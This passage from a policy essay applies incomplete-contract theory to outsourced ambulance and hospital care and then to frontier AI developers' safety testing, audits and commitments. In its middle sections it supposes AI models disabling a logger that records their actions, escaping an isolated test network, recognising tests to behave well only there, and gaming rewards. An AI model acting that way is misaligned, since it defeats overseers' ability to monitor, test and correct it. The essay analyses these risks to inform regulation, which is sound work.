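The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs its own hospitals. Veterans aged 65 and over can use these or go to private hospitals, where Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays for their care. According to NBER's *VA Hospital Care Improves Health and Lowers Cost*, those who choose the VA are sicker on average, so a simple comparison would understate the quality of its care. *Is There a VA Advantage?* (Chan, Card and Taylor, 2023) instead relies on the fact that chance partly determines which ambulance picks up a patient, which in turn affects the hospital the patient reaches. In Stockholm, by contrast, the neighbourhood determined the hospital, and the ambulance crew varied.

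Chan and colleagues found that going to a VA hospital reduced deaths within 28 days by 46 percent, or 4.5 percentage points, and reduced spending by 21 percent. A companion study in the *BMJ* found a smaller advantage. According to Medical Xpress (2022), it covered more than 580,000 veterans who arrived by ambulance between 2001 and 2018, and adjusted 30-day mortality was 20 percent lower at VA hospitals. The study could adjust only for recorded differences between patients, so if VA patients were also sicker in ways that nobody recorded, the 20 percent understates the advantage.

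Lower Medicare spending at a public hospital is little evidence about whether a company on a fixed payment would cut too far. It seems to contradict the 1997 model, in which private costs are always lower, but the model assumes that a private owner receives a fixed price and gains by doing less. Many American doctors and hospitals instead earn more by doing more. Medicare's spending also differs from what the care costs the hospital.

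The VA differs from private hospitals in many ways besides ownership. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Study suggests veterans are more likely to survive after receiving emergency care* (2022) quotes the researchers on its integrated records, emphasis on primary care, low charges and salaried doctors. A private hospital system could adopt most of these. Many private American hospitals are also non-profit, so they have no shareholders to collect the savings. The veterans' results are strong evidence that a public provider can be both better and cheaper, but they reveal little about how much ownership contributed.

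### Why the results differ

| Study | Could users choose? | Spending | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knutsson and Tyrefors, ambulances | No | Private about 20% lower per hour | Private 1.4% higher over three years |
| Bergman and colleagues, elderly care | Rarely | 1.7% lower per resident after outsourcing | 1.7% lower after outsourcing |
| Chan and colleagues, veterans | Often, but the study relies on chance | VA 21% lower over 28 days | VA 46% lower over 28 days |

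Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that choice of provider may explain why their result differs from those for Swedish elderly care and German hospitals. Wübker and Wuckel found that for-profit German hospitals treated common conditions at least as well as public ones. The explanation is plausible for the hospitals but fits the nursing homes poorly, because the 2012 version of the elderly care research reports that only a tiny fraction of private provision let residents choose.

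Being able to judge quality may matter more. An ambulance patient meets the crew once and usually cannot tell whether it has missed a minor stroke. Nursing home residents stay for a year or two. About three-quarters of those in Sweden had dementia, but their relatives could visit and complain. Bergman and colleagues cite Chou, who found worse care in for-profit homes than in non-profit ones only when the resident had dementia or no close living relatives.

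The buyers also differed in how they could respond to poor care. Municipalities signed nursing home contracts for just under four years on average, often with an option to extend them. Until a new procurement law in 2008, they had considerable freedom to choose operators, so a company with a bad record could lose its next contract. Stockholm County awarded its ambulance contracts to the lowest bidder until 2011, when quality began to count for a quarter of the bid. Konkurrensverket (2025), Sweden's competition authority, concludes that suppliers who have won a public contract often have too little incentive to deliver high quality, unlike suppliers in private business, where long relationships and trust count for more.

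The nursing home operators also seem to have cut costs much less than the ambulance companies, which left less room for the cuts to do damage. Private ambulances were 20 percent cheaper by the hour, while outsourcing reduced the average cost per nursing home resident by 1.7 percent. Even if private homes accounted for all of that reduction, they would have been only about 6 percent cheaper.

The remaining explanation is that elderly care had more room for improvement. Municipal homes had faced no competition, and better management could plausibly make a difference over a stay of many months. Ambulance crews follow detailed guidelines and use prescribed equipment. The companies did respond faster, but that benefit was smaller than the harm from the diagnoses they missed. However, nobody measured the room for improvement beforehand, so it is easy to make this explanation fit any result.

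Timbro (2026), a Swedish free-market think tank, interprets the research on private health care more favourably. It concludes that private providers are often cheaper and at least as good as public ones, and that results improve when more providers compete for patients, though the effects depend on how the system is designed. The ambulance study conflicts with this less than it seems to, because Stockholm's ambulance companies competed for contracts about every five years rather than for patients.

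### Would a stricter contract have helped?

As with the detention centre at Elizabeth, the problem in Stockholm may be that the county wrote a poor contract, or that nobody can write a good one for this service. The county changed its requirements substantially in a 2017 tender, which gives researchers a chance to find out. In *Upphandla bättre*, a research funding application, Tyrefors (2024) proposed to repeat the comparison with data from 2017 to 2023, and said he knew of no study that had tested whether stricter requirements overcome the problem. The project is due to end in July 2027, and its page on the website of the research institute IFN, *Procure Better*, lists no results so far.

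Even a clear result may be hard to interpret, because the operators changed along with the contracts. Falck (2019), a private ambulance company, announced that it had taken over a third district in February 2019 and now ran more than half of the county's ambulances. If the gap in deaths narrows after that, the cause could be the new contract terms or the new operator.

The county could also tie fines directly to mortality, but Tyrefors and Knutsson (2020) argue in the newspaper article *Privata ambulanser snabbare men fler patienter dör* that crews would then protect themselves by taking people to hospital unnecessarily, which would overload emergency departments. They add that ever more detailed contracts would make it harder for companies to keep costs down, which was the reason for hiring them. They conclude that ambulance care is poorly suited to outsourcing.

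Chance differences in death rates are another obstacle. Suppose the county compared 40,000 private call-outs with 40,000 similar public ones in a single year. If 31 percent of patients died within three years, the two groups' death rates would typically differ by about 0.3 percentage points through chance alone, not much less than the 0.42 points that Knutsson and Tyrefors found. An annual fine based on this comparison would often punish the wrong company. Five years of data would reduce the typical chance difference to about 0.15 points, but the county would have to wait three more years to count the last deaths, and by then the contract would have ended. Mortality can therefore be verified in principle but is of little use as a contract term.

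### Lessons for other industries

Outsourcing was associated with more deaths in one Swedish service and fewer in another, so neither the size nor the direction of these effects carries over to other industries. All three studies concern publicly funded care. Knutsson and Tyrefors caution that their findings may not apply where customers can assess quality, markets are competitive or government works badly.

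The companies' response to measurement is more likely to apply elsewhere. Stockholm's private crews were faster at what the county timed, including the journey to the patient, even though there was no fine for a slow journey. The county tried to protect the rest of the service by requiring a qualified nurse in every ambulance, but that was not enough. Any buyer who specifies qualifications, hours or procedures because results are too hard to specify runs the same risk.

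Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest non-profit operators as a compromise, because they have less reason to cut quality for money. Several nursing home studies they cite found better care in non-profit homes. But Bergman and colleagues cite Grabowski and Stevenson, who followed American homes that changed owner and found no resulting change in quality. Grabowski and Stevenson concluded that earlier studies had mistaken differences between homes for effects of ownership.

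Detecting the harm in Stockholm required data on a million call-outs, county records of which patients had died, and a public provider serving the same area. Few industries have equivalents of all three. AI developers, for example, have no public counterpart serving the same users. The model assumes that the buyer can see quality fall, but for years the county had no sign that the faster ambulances were also more dangerous. Where the feared harm is a rare disaster, there may be no death rate to compare until it happens, so a clean record is weak evidence that a company has not cut safety too much.

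## Which alignment and security work cannot be put in a contract

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the terms of the 1997 model, the company is the owner, and its facility consists of the trained AI model, the computers that run it and its weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine the model's output. A developer that rents its computers still counts as their owner here because it decides how to use them.

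Where no contract or law decides, the company chooses how long to test a model, who may use it, what to do about a worrying result and when to release it. Cost-cutting effort e then means finding ways to release a model with fewer testers, less computing power for tests or less delay. The damage b(e) is the expected harm to other people from doing less alignment or security work. Alignment work aims to make a model reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and to find out whether it does. Security work aims to protect the weights from theft, and models and their test environments from unauthorised access or action.

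Unlike a prison, an AI model can be copied. A thief who copies the weights can use the model however he likes, so in effect he acquires the residual control rights over his copy. The company would lose its secrets and perhaps some customers, so it has its own reason to guard the weights. But most of the people the thief might harm have no dealings with the company.

### Customers, governments and the public

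Hart and colleagues' model fits a frontier developer worst in its assumption that consumers cannot buy the service in the market, which makes the government the only customer. Leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), and most of these users deal directly with the developer. It helps to consider separately a developer's relations with its customers, with governments that buy from it and with the general public.

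A business customer can write contract terms on price, availability and confidentiality. It also notices much of the quality that the contract doesn't cover. If a model writes code that does not run, the customer sees this and can try another supplier. The customer has much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon, and little reason to pay extra to prevent it.

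A government that buys AI looks more like the G of the 1997 model, but G stands for everyone except the manager, while a defence ministry buys for its own purposes and may even want fewer restrictions than the developer does. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg discuss such a case in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). They point out that Anthropic, which had clashed with the Pentagon, risks losing revenue if its commitment to safety leads it to decline government work.

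The public has no contract with AI developers. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that markets may supply too little safety because the benefits spread to everyone while the developer bears the costs. Each company can also rely on the efforts of the others. They add that some safety work also advances a model's capabilities. Companies have commercial reasons to do that work, so safety work that protects only outsiders is most at risk of being cut.

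A company could in principle bind itself through its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI both operate through public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Eldar and Ørberg think the two companies' structures create quite different incentives, but they note that courts generally defer to a board's judgement and that "beneficial AI" is not a precise operational standard. A promise in a charter is therefore hard to enforce, like a vague clause in a contract.

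Hart and colleagues suggest that a regulation is itself an incomplete contract. If so, the rules for AI developers are the public's contract with them, and the state plays the role of G. Unlike a government that contracts for a prison, the state pays nothing here, so a developer that goes beyond the rules gets no share of the improvement from G and must hope that customers will pay for it. However, a legislature that finds a gap in the rules can amend them without buying the company's consent, while a government would have to bargain to change a prison contract. The legislature still has to find the gap and describe what it wants in words that an inspector or a court can apply.

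### When the contract is the AI's own reward

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the theory of incomplete contracts to the AI system itself. It treats the system as the party under contract and the reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour in training, as the contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

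Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons contracts are incomplete with the reasons AI rewards are misspecified. Designers cannot think of every circumstance, and spelling out the ones they do think of takes a lot of work. Some things people value cannot yet go into a reward because no known technique can teach them, which corresponds to a contract term that no court could verify. They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and propose building AI that fills the gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms and laws that surround any agreement.

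Reward misspecification is a problem between a designer and a machine, while the problem of ownership is between a company and the public and concerns how much work the company puts in. Either can occur without the other. A developer that spared no expense might still misspecify a reward, and one that knew exactly how to align its models might skip some of the steps to save money. But the gaps in rewards make the company harder to regulate. If nobody can write down in full how a model should behave, a legislature can't simply require that behaviour and has to regulate the developer's work instead.

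### What an outsider could verify

Some alignment and security work leaves records that would satisfy a court, but the records of other tasks do not show whether the company did the work well.

| Task | What an outsider can verify | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Running a named test | Logs and dated results | Which version to test and how hard to try |
| Publishing a safety report | That the report appeared, and when | What to include and how to word it |
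| Reporting an incident on time | When the report arrived | When it knew enough for the clock to start |
| Restricting access to weights | Lists of who has access | How hard to look for ways around the restrictions |
| Testing in depth | Staff, hours and number of runs | Whether the tests could have found the fault |
| Responding to an ambiguous warning | That someone reviewed it and signed | Whether to investigate, delay or carry on |
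| Isolating a test environment | The state of the network on the day of a check | How to keep it closed as engineers change it |
| Monitoring a model's activity | That logs and alarms exist | How carefully anyone reads them |

The first four tasks are largely verifiable and the last four largely are not, though none falls wholly on one side. A developer can delay even an incident-reporting deadline, which looks like the most enforceable term, by investigating slowly. The engrossed text of Illinois's new AI safety law gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical incident, but the clock starts only once the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred.

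The response to an ambiguous warning is probably the hardest to put into a rule. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An outsider can verify that those safeguards exist. But whether they were sufficient, or whether the companies should have waited, depends on a risk that nobody had managed to measure, so a careful company and a careless one could both defend the same decision.

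Better drafting would make parts of the lower four tasks enforceable. A rule can set a minimum number of test runs, or require an engineer to check the network before every test. Such rules set a minimum for the visible part of the work, but they do little for the part that depends on whether the people doing it are curious, sceptical and given enough time.

### Two tasks done badly within the rules

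Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for attempts to evade human oversight, using up-to-date methods, before releasing it. The cheapest way to keep the promise is to reuse the scenarios written for the previous model, because writing new ones takes skilled people several weeks. But the old scenarios may now be in the new model's training data. The developer can also run each scenario once instead of fifty times, and use short artificial tasks instead of realistic ones that last for days.

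Suppose that in three of the runs the model switches off a program that records its actions. The model might be trying to hide what it did, or it might have mistaken the program for a fault that was slowing it down. Finding out could take a month. The company could instead classify the three runs as errors in the test set-up, mention them in an appendix and release on schedule. Everything in its published report would be true. Nobody would even have to intend to cut corners, since a manager with a release date can produce the same result by approving fewer weeks of work.

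The same problem can arise in security work. Developers test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack practice computers on a closed network, which the written policy says is isolated from the internet. But the test needs software packages, and the safest way to supply them is to keep a local copy of every package and pay an engineer to maintain it. A cheaper way is to leave open a single filtered route to a download server, check the filter when the network is first set up, and rely on an automatic alarm. If the alarm goes off more often than the one engineer on duty can handle, the company can raise the alarm's threshold. An inspector would find a filter, a record of the check and a working alarm, and could reasonably accept that the network was isolated until a model found a way through.

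A regulator could make testing safer by forbidding all outside connections, and an inspector could verify the ban by looking at the cables. But testers could not then see what the model would do with a connection, so the test would be less informative. A rule that protects the enforceable part of safety work can weaken the part that cannot be enforced, and someone, at present a company employee, still has to judge how much risk to accept for a more realistic test.

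### Why test results settle so little

All of this matters more because outsiders cannot ignore the developer's effort and measure the safety of the finished model, the way a laboratory measures a contaminant in water. The available tests can reveal a fault but cannot establish that there is none.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every thousand sessions. If it handles a million sessions a day, it will do so about a thousand times a day. A company that runs 100 test sessions has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and it must run about 3,000 to bring that chance down to 5 percent. If one company runs 100 sessions, another runs 3,000, and neither sees the failure, both can truthfully report that they tested the model and found no problem, though the second spent thirty times as much on testing.

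That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests, which makes reliable testing before release harder. If the same model recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those, the dangerous behaviour appears in one test session out of 10,000, and the chance that 3,000 sessions reveal nothing rises from 5 percent to 74 percent. Ten times as many sessions would make up for this, but no number would be enough if the model recognised every test.

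Tests of what a model can do have a related weakness, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. A model often does better with more time, more attempts, extra tools or more training. A patient criminal would try all of these, so a test that leaves them out will understate what he could do with the model.

In both cases the cheaper test also tends to produce the more reassuring result, which is unusual. A prison that hires poor guards will probably have more recorded fights, and an ambulance company that hires poor crews may eventually have more recorded deaths. But a developer that tests its models superficially will find fewer problems than one that tests them thoroughly, and anyone who compares their published reports may well conclude that the careless developer has the safer model.

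With frontier AI, unlike in the 1997 model, the state can observe less of the damage than the company can, and the company may not know how much risk it has taken on. A contract cannot depend on a quantity that neither side can observe. Maskin and Tirole's announcement schemes cannot either, because they were designed for facts that both parties know. But the obstacle is partly scientific and may shrink. If researchers found a reliable way to detect from a model's internal workings that it had recognised it was being tested, regulators would have something new to require.

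### Safety cases and the European code

Several schemes try to extend what outsiders can enforce. One is the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long relied on safety cases. When a rule prescribes tests, the regulator has to make sure they are sufficient, whereas a safety case requires the developer to persuade a reviewer that they are. Thin testing therefore weakens the developer's argument.

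A competent reviewer can check that the evidence exists and that the conclusion follows from it. It is much harder for her to verify the premises, for instance that the model did not recognise the tests. She also needs a standard for "safe enough". Relying on a reviewer resembles a kind of incomplete contract listed by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in which the parties deliberately leave a gap for a better-informed third party to fill later. How well this works depends on the reviewer, who must be independent of the developer and know almost as much about the model as the developer does.

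The European Union partly takes this approach. Its AI Act places duties on the providers of models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The think tank interface sees the code as the product of a dilemma for regulators, in which very specific rules go out of date before they apply and vague ones leave companies unsure what compliance requires.

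The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets specific paperwork requirements and deadlines that an official could verify from a desk. A company that signs must write a safety framework and confirm it at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. It must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, review the framework at least once a year after release and keep a dated log of changes.

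The signatory has much more freedom over substance. It defines its own risk tiers and its own criteria for when a risk is acceptable, though it must justify them. It also chooses the "appropriate" points at which to run lighter tests between full assessments. In its framework, it must describe whether input from outsiders such as governments influences the decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process. A company that gives outsiders no such influence can comply by writing that down, so the owner keeps the right to decide about release.

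A company that shades quality cannot settle the matter by showing that it followed the code to the letter. The code's commitments must be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. To use these provisions against a company, however, the AI Office would have to show that the company's work fell short of that purpose, and evidence of such a shortfall is hard to obtain.

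The code also covers how thoroughly models must be tested. *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, summarises the relevant appendix. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to draw out what a model can do, and must match the resources of the people who might misuse it. Such a standard rises as methods improve, unlike a fixed list of tests. But it depends on what the best-informed people in the field are doing, and most of them work for the companies concerned.

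External evaluators could narrow the gap in knowledge. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that the code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders assess their models. Signatories must give them access that includes a model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. With this access, an evaluator could repeat the company's tests and check whether better testing gives a worse result. The requirement does not apply if the company has already shown the model to be as safe as an earlier one, or cannot find an evaluator after "reasonable efforts". A company might honestly fail to find one if it offers a low fee and only two weeks for the work.

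AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the external evaluations and published summaries as a significant improvement, given that several companies had released no safety framework at all. That seems right compared with having no rule. The code requires a company to put its commitments in writing, and an official can later use them against it.

### Audits in Illinois and California

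Illinois has gone further in checking whether companies do what they have written. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, says it is the only state that requires independent audits of large frontier developers. From 2028, each developer must hire an outside auditor every year to examine whether it has complied with the act and how good its internal controls are. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another firm's analysis, describes this as a move from making companies document their processes to making them show that those processes work as intended.

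Most details of the audit appear in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final act. In that version, the audit applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor may see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the work. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

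An audit of this kind should catch obvious breaches. If a framework promises a test before every release and the company skips one, the auditor can see that the log is missing. Regular inspection by someone with access to the files, which the detention centre at Elizabeth largely lacked, would be a real improvement.

But the developer writes the framework that it must comply with. The text lists ten subjects for the framework to address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. It requires the developer to describe its approach to each, but sets no standard for how good that approach must be. Prison accreditation had the same weakness. The auditor then judges whether the developer has "substantially" complied with its framework. A developer that promises fifty runs of every scenario and manages forty has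 to explain the deviation, which it could have avoided by promising only "appropriate testing". This gives developers a reason to make their commitments vaguer in the next year's version.

Choosing the auditor also gives the company some influence. The company can hire a different auditor each year, so an auditor with few other clients has a reason to be agreeable even though the fee is fixed. The company may also require the auditor to work on its premises and take no copies away. This is a sensible way to protect secrets from theft, but it leaves less material for anyone who later wants to check the auditor's work.

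The reporting duty is narrow. In the engrossed text, stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. An escape from a test network in which nobody was hurt would qualify only under other headings, for example if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Harm qualifies under the catastrophe heading only if it reaches more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Developers may therefore not have to report near misses, the events from which a regulator could learn most about careless security. Better drafting could close this gap, since it is reasonably easy to verify whether someone copied the weights. The European code, by contrast, lists near misses among the grounds for reassessing a framework.

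MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the state attorney general can enforce the AI safety laws of Illinois, California and New York, and that private citizens cannot sue under them. It adds that the Illinois audit requirement starts in 2028, which gives the field about a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law needs.

California has begun with the auditors themselves. Its new law AB 1405 obliges no developer to undergo an audit. From 2029 it will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to join a public register. MLex (2026) quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck, who calls the state's legislation a first step towards later audit requirements. (A companion law, SB 813, concerns organisations that verify AI systems.)

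The law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so the audit examines how the company manages its models. Auditors may not assess their own work or audit a company in which they have an interest. An individual may not audit matters they were materially responsible for as an employee during the previous twelve months. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only until the audit ends.

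Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, "to the extent appropriate standards are available". BSA, which represents software companies, opposed the bill, arguing that AI auditing was immature and that the bill would short-circuit the creation of global standards. The industry has an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection has some merit. A financial auditor can compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules, while an AI auditor has no comparable rule for how long to investigate three strange test runs.

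The California law requires the audit report to state its own limits, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access. This requirement may be more useful than its place in a long list suggests. It does not make the missing work verifiable, but it lets a reader avoid mistaking an unexamined question for a satisfactory answer. However, the law requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company and contains no general duty to publish it.

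### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page statement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it at length. Each company agrees to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models do not hack or gain access to other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator both check that the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

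The accord covers more of the work in the lower half of the table than the Illinois duty to report does. It explicitly includes monitoring and unintended access, and it applies to models still in training, before any customer has seen them. But the external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a company that chose a high threshold for its alarms would pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, and the companies will develop the standards at meetings among themselves.

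Nobody can enforce the AI Responsibility Accord in court. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president described the approach as self-policing. The signatories say that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. If a legislature copied the current wording, companies would face penalties, but each would still be judged against whatever it had intended.

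### How audits could shift the savings

Audits may also change where a company economises. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, whom Hart and colleagues cite, showed that strong incentives to pursue one objective can lead people to neglect others. Stockholm's private ambulance crews likewise did best at the tasks the county timed. An earlier version of Hart and colleagues' 1997 paper allowed for something similar by making cost-cutting and quality improvement compete for the manager's effort, but the published model treats their costs as separate. That competition is hard to avoid in a safety team with a fixed number of staff, because time spent preparing documents for the auditor reduces the time left to find out why the model switched off its log.

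The company could hire more people, and a large developer can afford to. An auditor could also make neglect riskier by choosing a few ambiguous warnings at random each year and asking the staff to explain how they handled them. The Illinois text calls for a detailed assessment of internal controls, which seems to leave room for this. The auditor could rarely prove a violation, because the company's framework would seldom specify how to handle such warnings. But the staff would not know in advance which decisions they would have to defend to another expert, so they might keep better notes on all of them.

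## What is known about how much safety developers provide

To show that a developer had shaded quality, an investigator would have to establish that it cut back on some precaution and kept the saving, and that its models or test environments became less safe as a result. The investigator would also have to establish that the developer knew, or could have found out, that the cut would reduce safety, because otherwise it made an honest mistake. Finally, the cut must have breached no duty that a court or regulator could enforce. If it did breach one, the public mainly needs better enforcement, as it did at the Elizabeth detention centre.

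A case that met all four conditions would still not show that the developer had cut safety too far. In the 1997 model, the savings from some cuts exceed the damage, and a well-run company should make those cuts. To call a cut excessive, the investigator would also need a rough estimate of the damage, b(e), and nobody has a reliable one for AI. Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how many people and chips a company assigns to safety, how long it lets others test its models, and what goes wrong.

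### Headcounts and budgets

In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough estimate of how many people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, she counted about 373, or about 3.4 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

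Mentat objects that the count lacks a definition of safety staff. The definition matters because a narrow one could include only engineers who study how a future model might deceive its developers, while a broad one could also include those who train a model to refuse dangerous requests and those who guard the weights.

The companies could disclose how much safety work they do but have mostly chosen not to. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical staff worked on each of their safety teams. It told them to count each person once and to separate work on current products from longer-term research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported "10+" people working on the safety of current products.

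The share of a developer's staff who work on safety can also fall because the company hires more people for other jobs, which does not in itself make any model less safe. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found that sales and related jobs rose within about a year from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open positions, and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. Testing a model before release takes about the same number of people whether it will have a thousand customers or a million. Monitoring for misuse after release takes more people as the number of customers grows, so a fall in the share of staff who do that work would be more worrying.

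Budget figures are even less informative about safety. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing power for research and development, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. These figures come from press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. They don't list safety spending separately. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026, but Epoch AI's breakdown of their spending has no line for safety either.

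Even a company that wanted to publish its safety spending would find it hard to calculate. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so an accountant could count all, half or none of the cost as safety spending. If Anthropic reclassified a tenth of its research computing between safety and other work, its reported safety spending would change by $410 million without any change to its models.

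These figures show only that the companies assign a small part of their staff to work labeled safety. None of them meets even the first of the four conditions, because a single headcount cannot show that a company cut back without an earlier one to compare it with.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

One developer once put a number on its safety effort. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" (computing power, mostly on specialised chips) to the problem over the next four years.

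This promise leaves a lot open. "Secured to date" fixes the base at what OpenAI had in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. OpenAI called the new team its chief bet but expected many teams to contribute, so computing power used elsewhere in the company might count too. The announcement also set no timetable. A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune that its members never learned whether they would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the promised amount in the fourth year (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

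Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year. Depending on the reading, the promise amounted to between 20 and 80 units over the four years. The most generous reading is 20 units a year, so if the company had grown to 1,000 units by the last year, the problem would get only 2 percent of that year's total.

Kahn's evidence suggests the team did not get even the smaller amounts of computing power it needed. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told him it never received close to 20 percent. Executives set its budget each quarter and routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Five sources supported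 his account and said the shortage worsened after Sutskever voted in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members, ten months after announcing it.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. According to Kahn, they put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. They were defending a different kind of safety work, and the passages Kahn quotes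 include no figure for computing power.

Of the cases on the public record, this one comes closest to passing the test. If the sources are right, the company kept the saving, since it could use the chips that the team did not get for other work. The executives who refused the requests knew what they were refusing. The promise would also have been very hard to enforce, because it had no agreed measure and its four years run until July 2027. On the reading that left most of the computing power to the last year, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise when it dissolved the team.

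This case does not meet the condition that safety falls. The team was studying systems that did not yet exist, so its lack of chips did not make any model in use more dangerous. In the terms of the 1997 model, OpenAI's conduct looks more like too little quality innovation than too much cost-cutting. The model predicts both from a private owner.

The evidence also has weaknesses, because Kahn's sources were anonymous and some may have resented losing a contest over resources. But they had a reason to stay anonymous, since OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Such clauses make shading harder to detect, because the people who see a company refuse a precaution are mostly its own employees.

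A newer commitment has a similar gap. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation committed in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within twelve months. "AI resilience" is a core focus, and the money comes from a larger commitment that also covers health and curing disease. The total is easy to verify, but the commitment does not specify how much will go to AI safety.

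### What the companies publish

Research output is easier to count than spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of papers. An AI model read the titles and estimated how likely each was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. The share was rising at OpenAI, was rising slightly at Google DeepMind, and had clearly fallen at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety.

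Finke doubts that publications measure what he wants to know, and readers gave him more reasons for doubt. One pointed out that he had left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where many of its safety articles appear exclusively. Another noted that Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its main AI models, which lowers the share of its publications that are about safety.

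A more serious problem is that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. A company might have 200 research projects, 20 of them on safety. If it publishes those 20 and 20 others, safety makes up half of its publications but only a tenth of its research. If it later publishes more of its other work, safety's share of its publications will fall even though it has cut no safety research. Finke allows that something like this may have happened at Anthropic.

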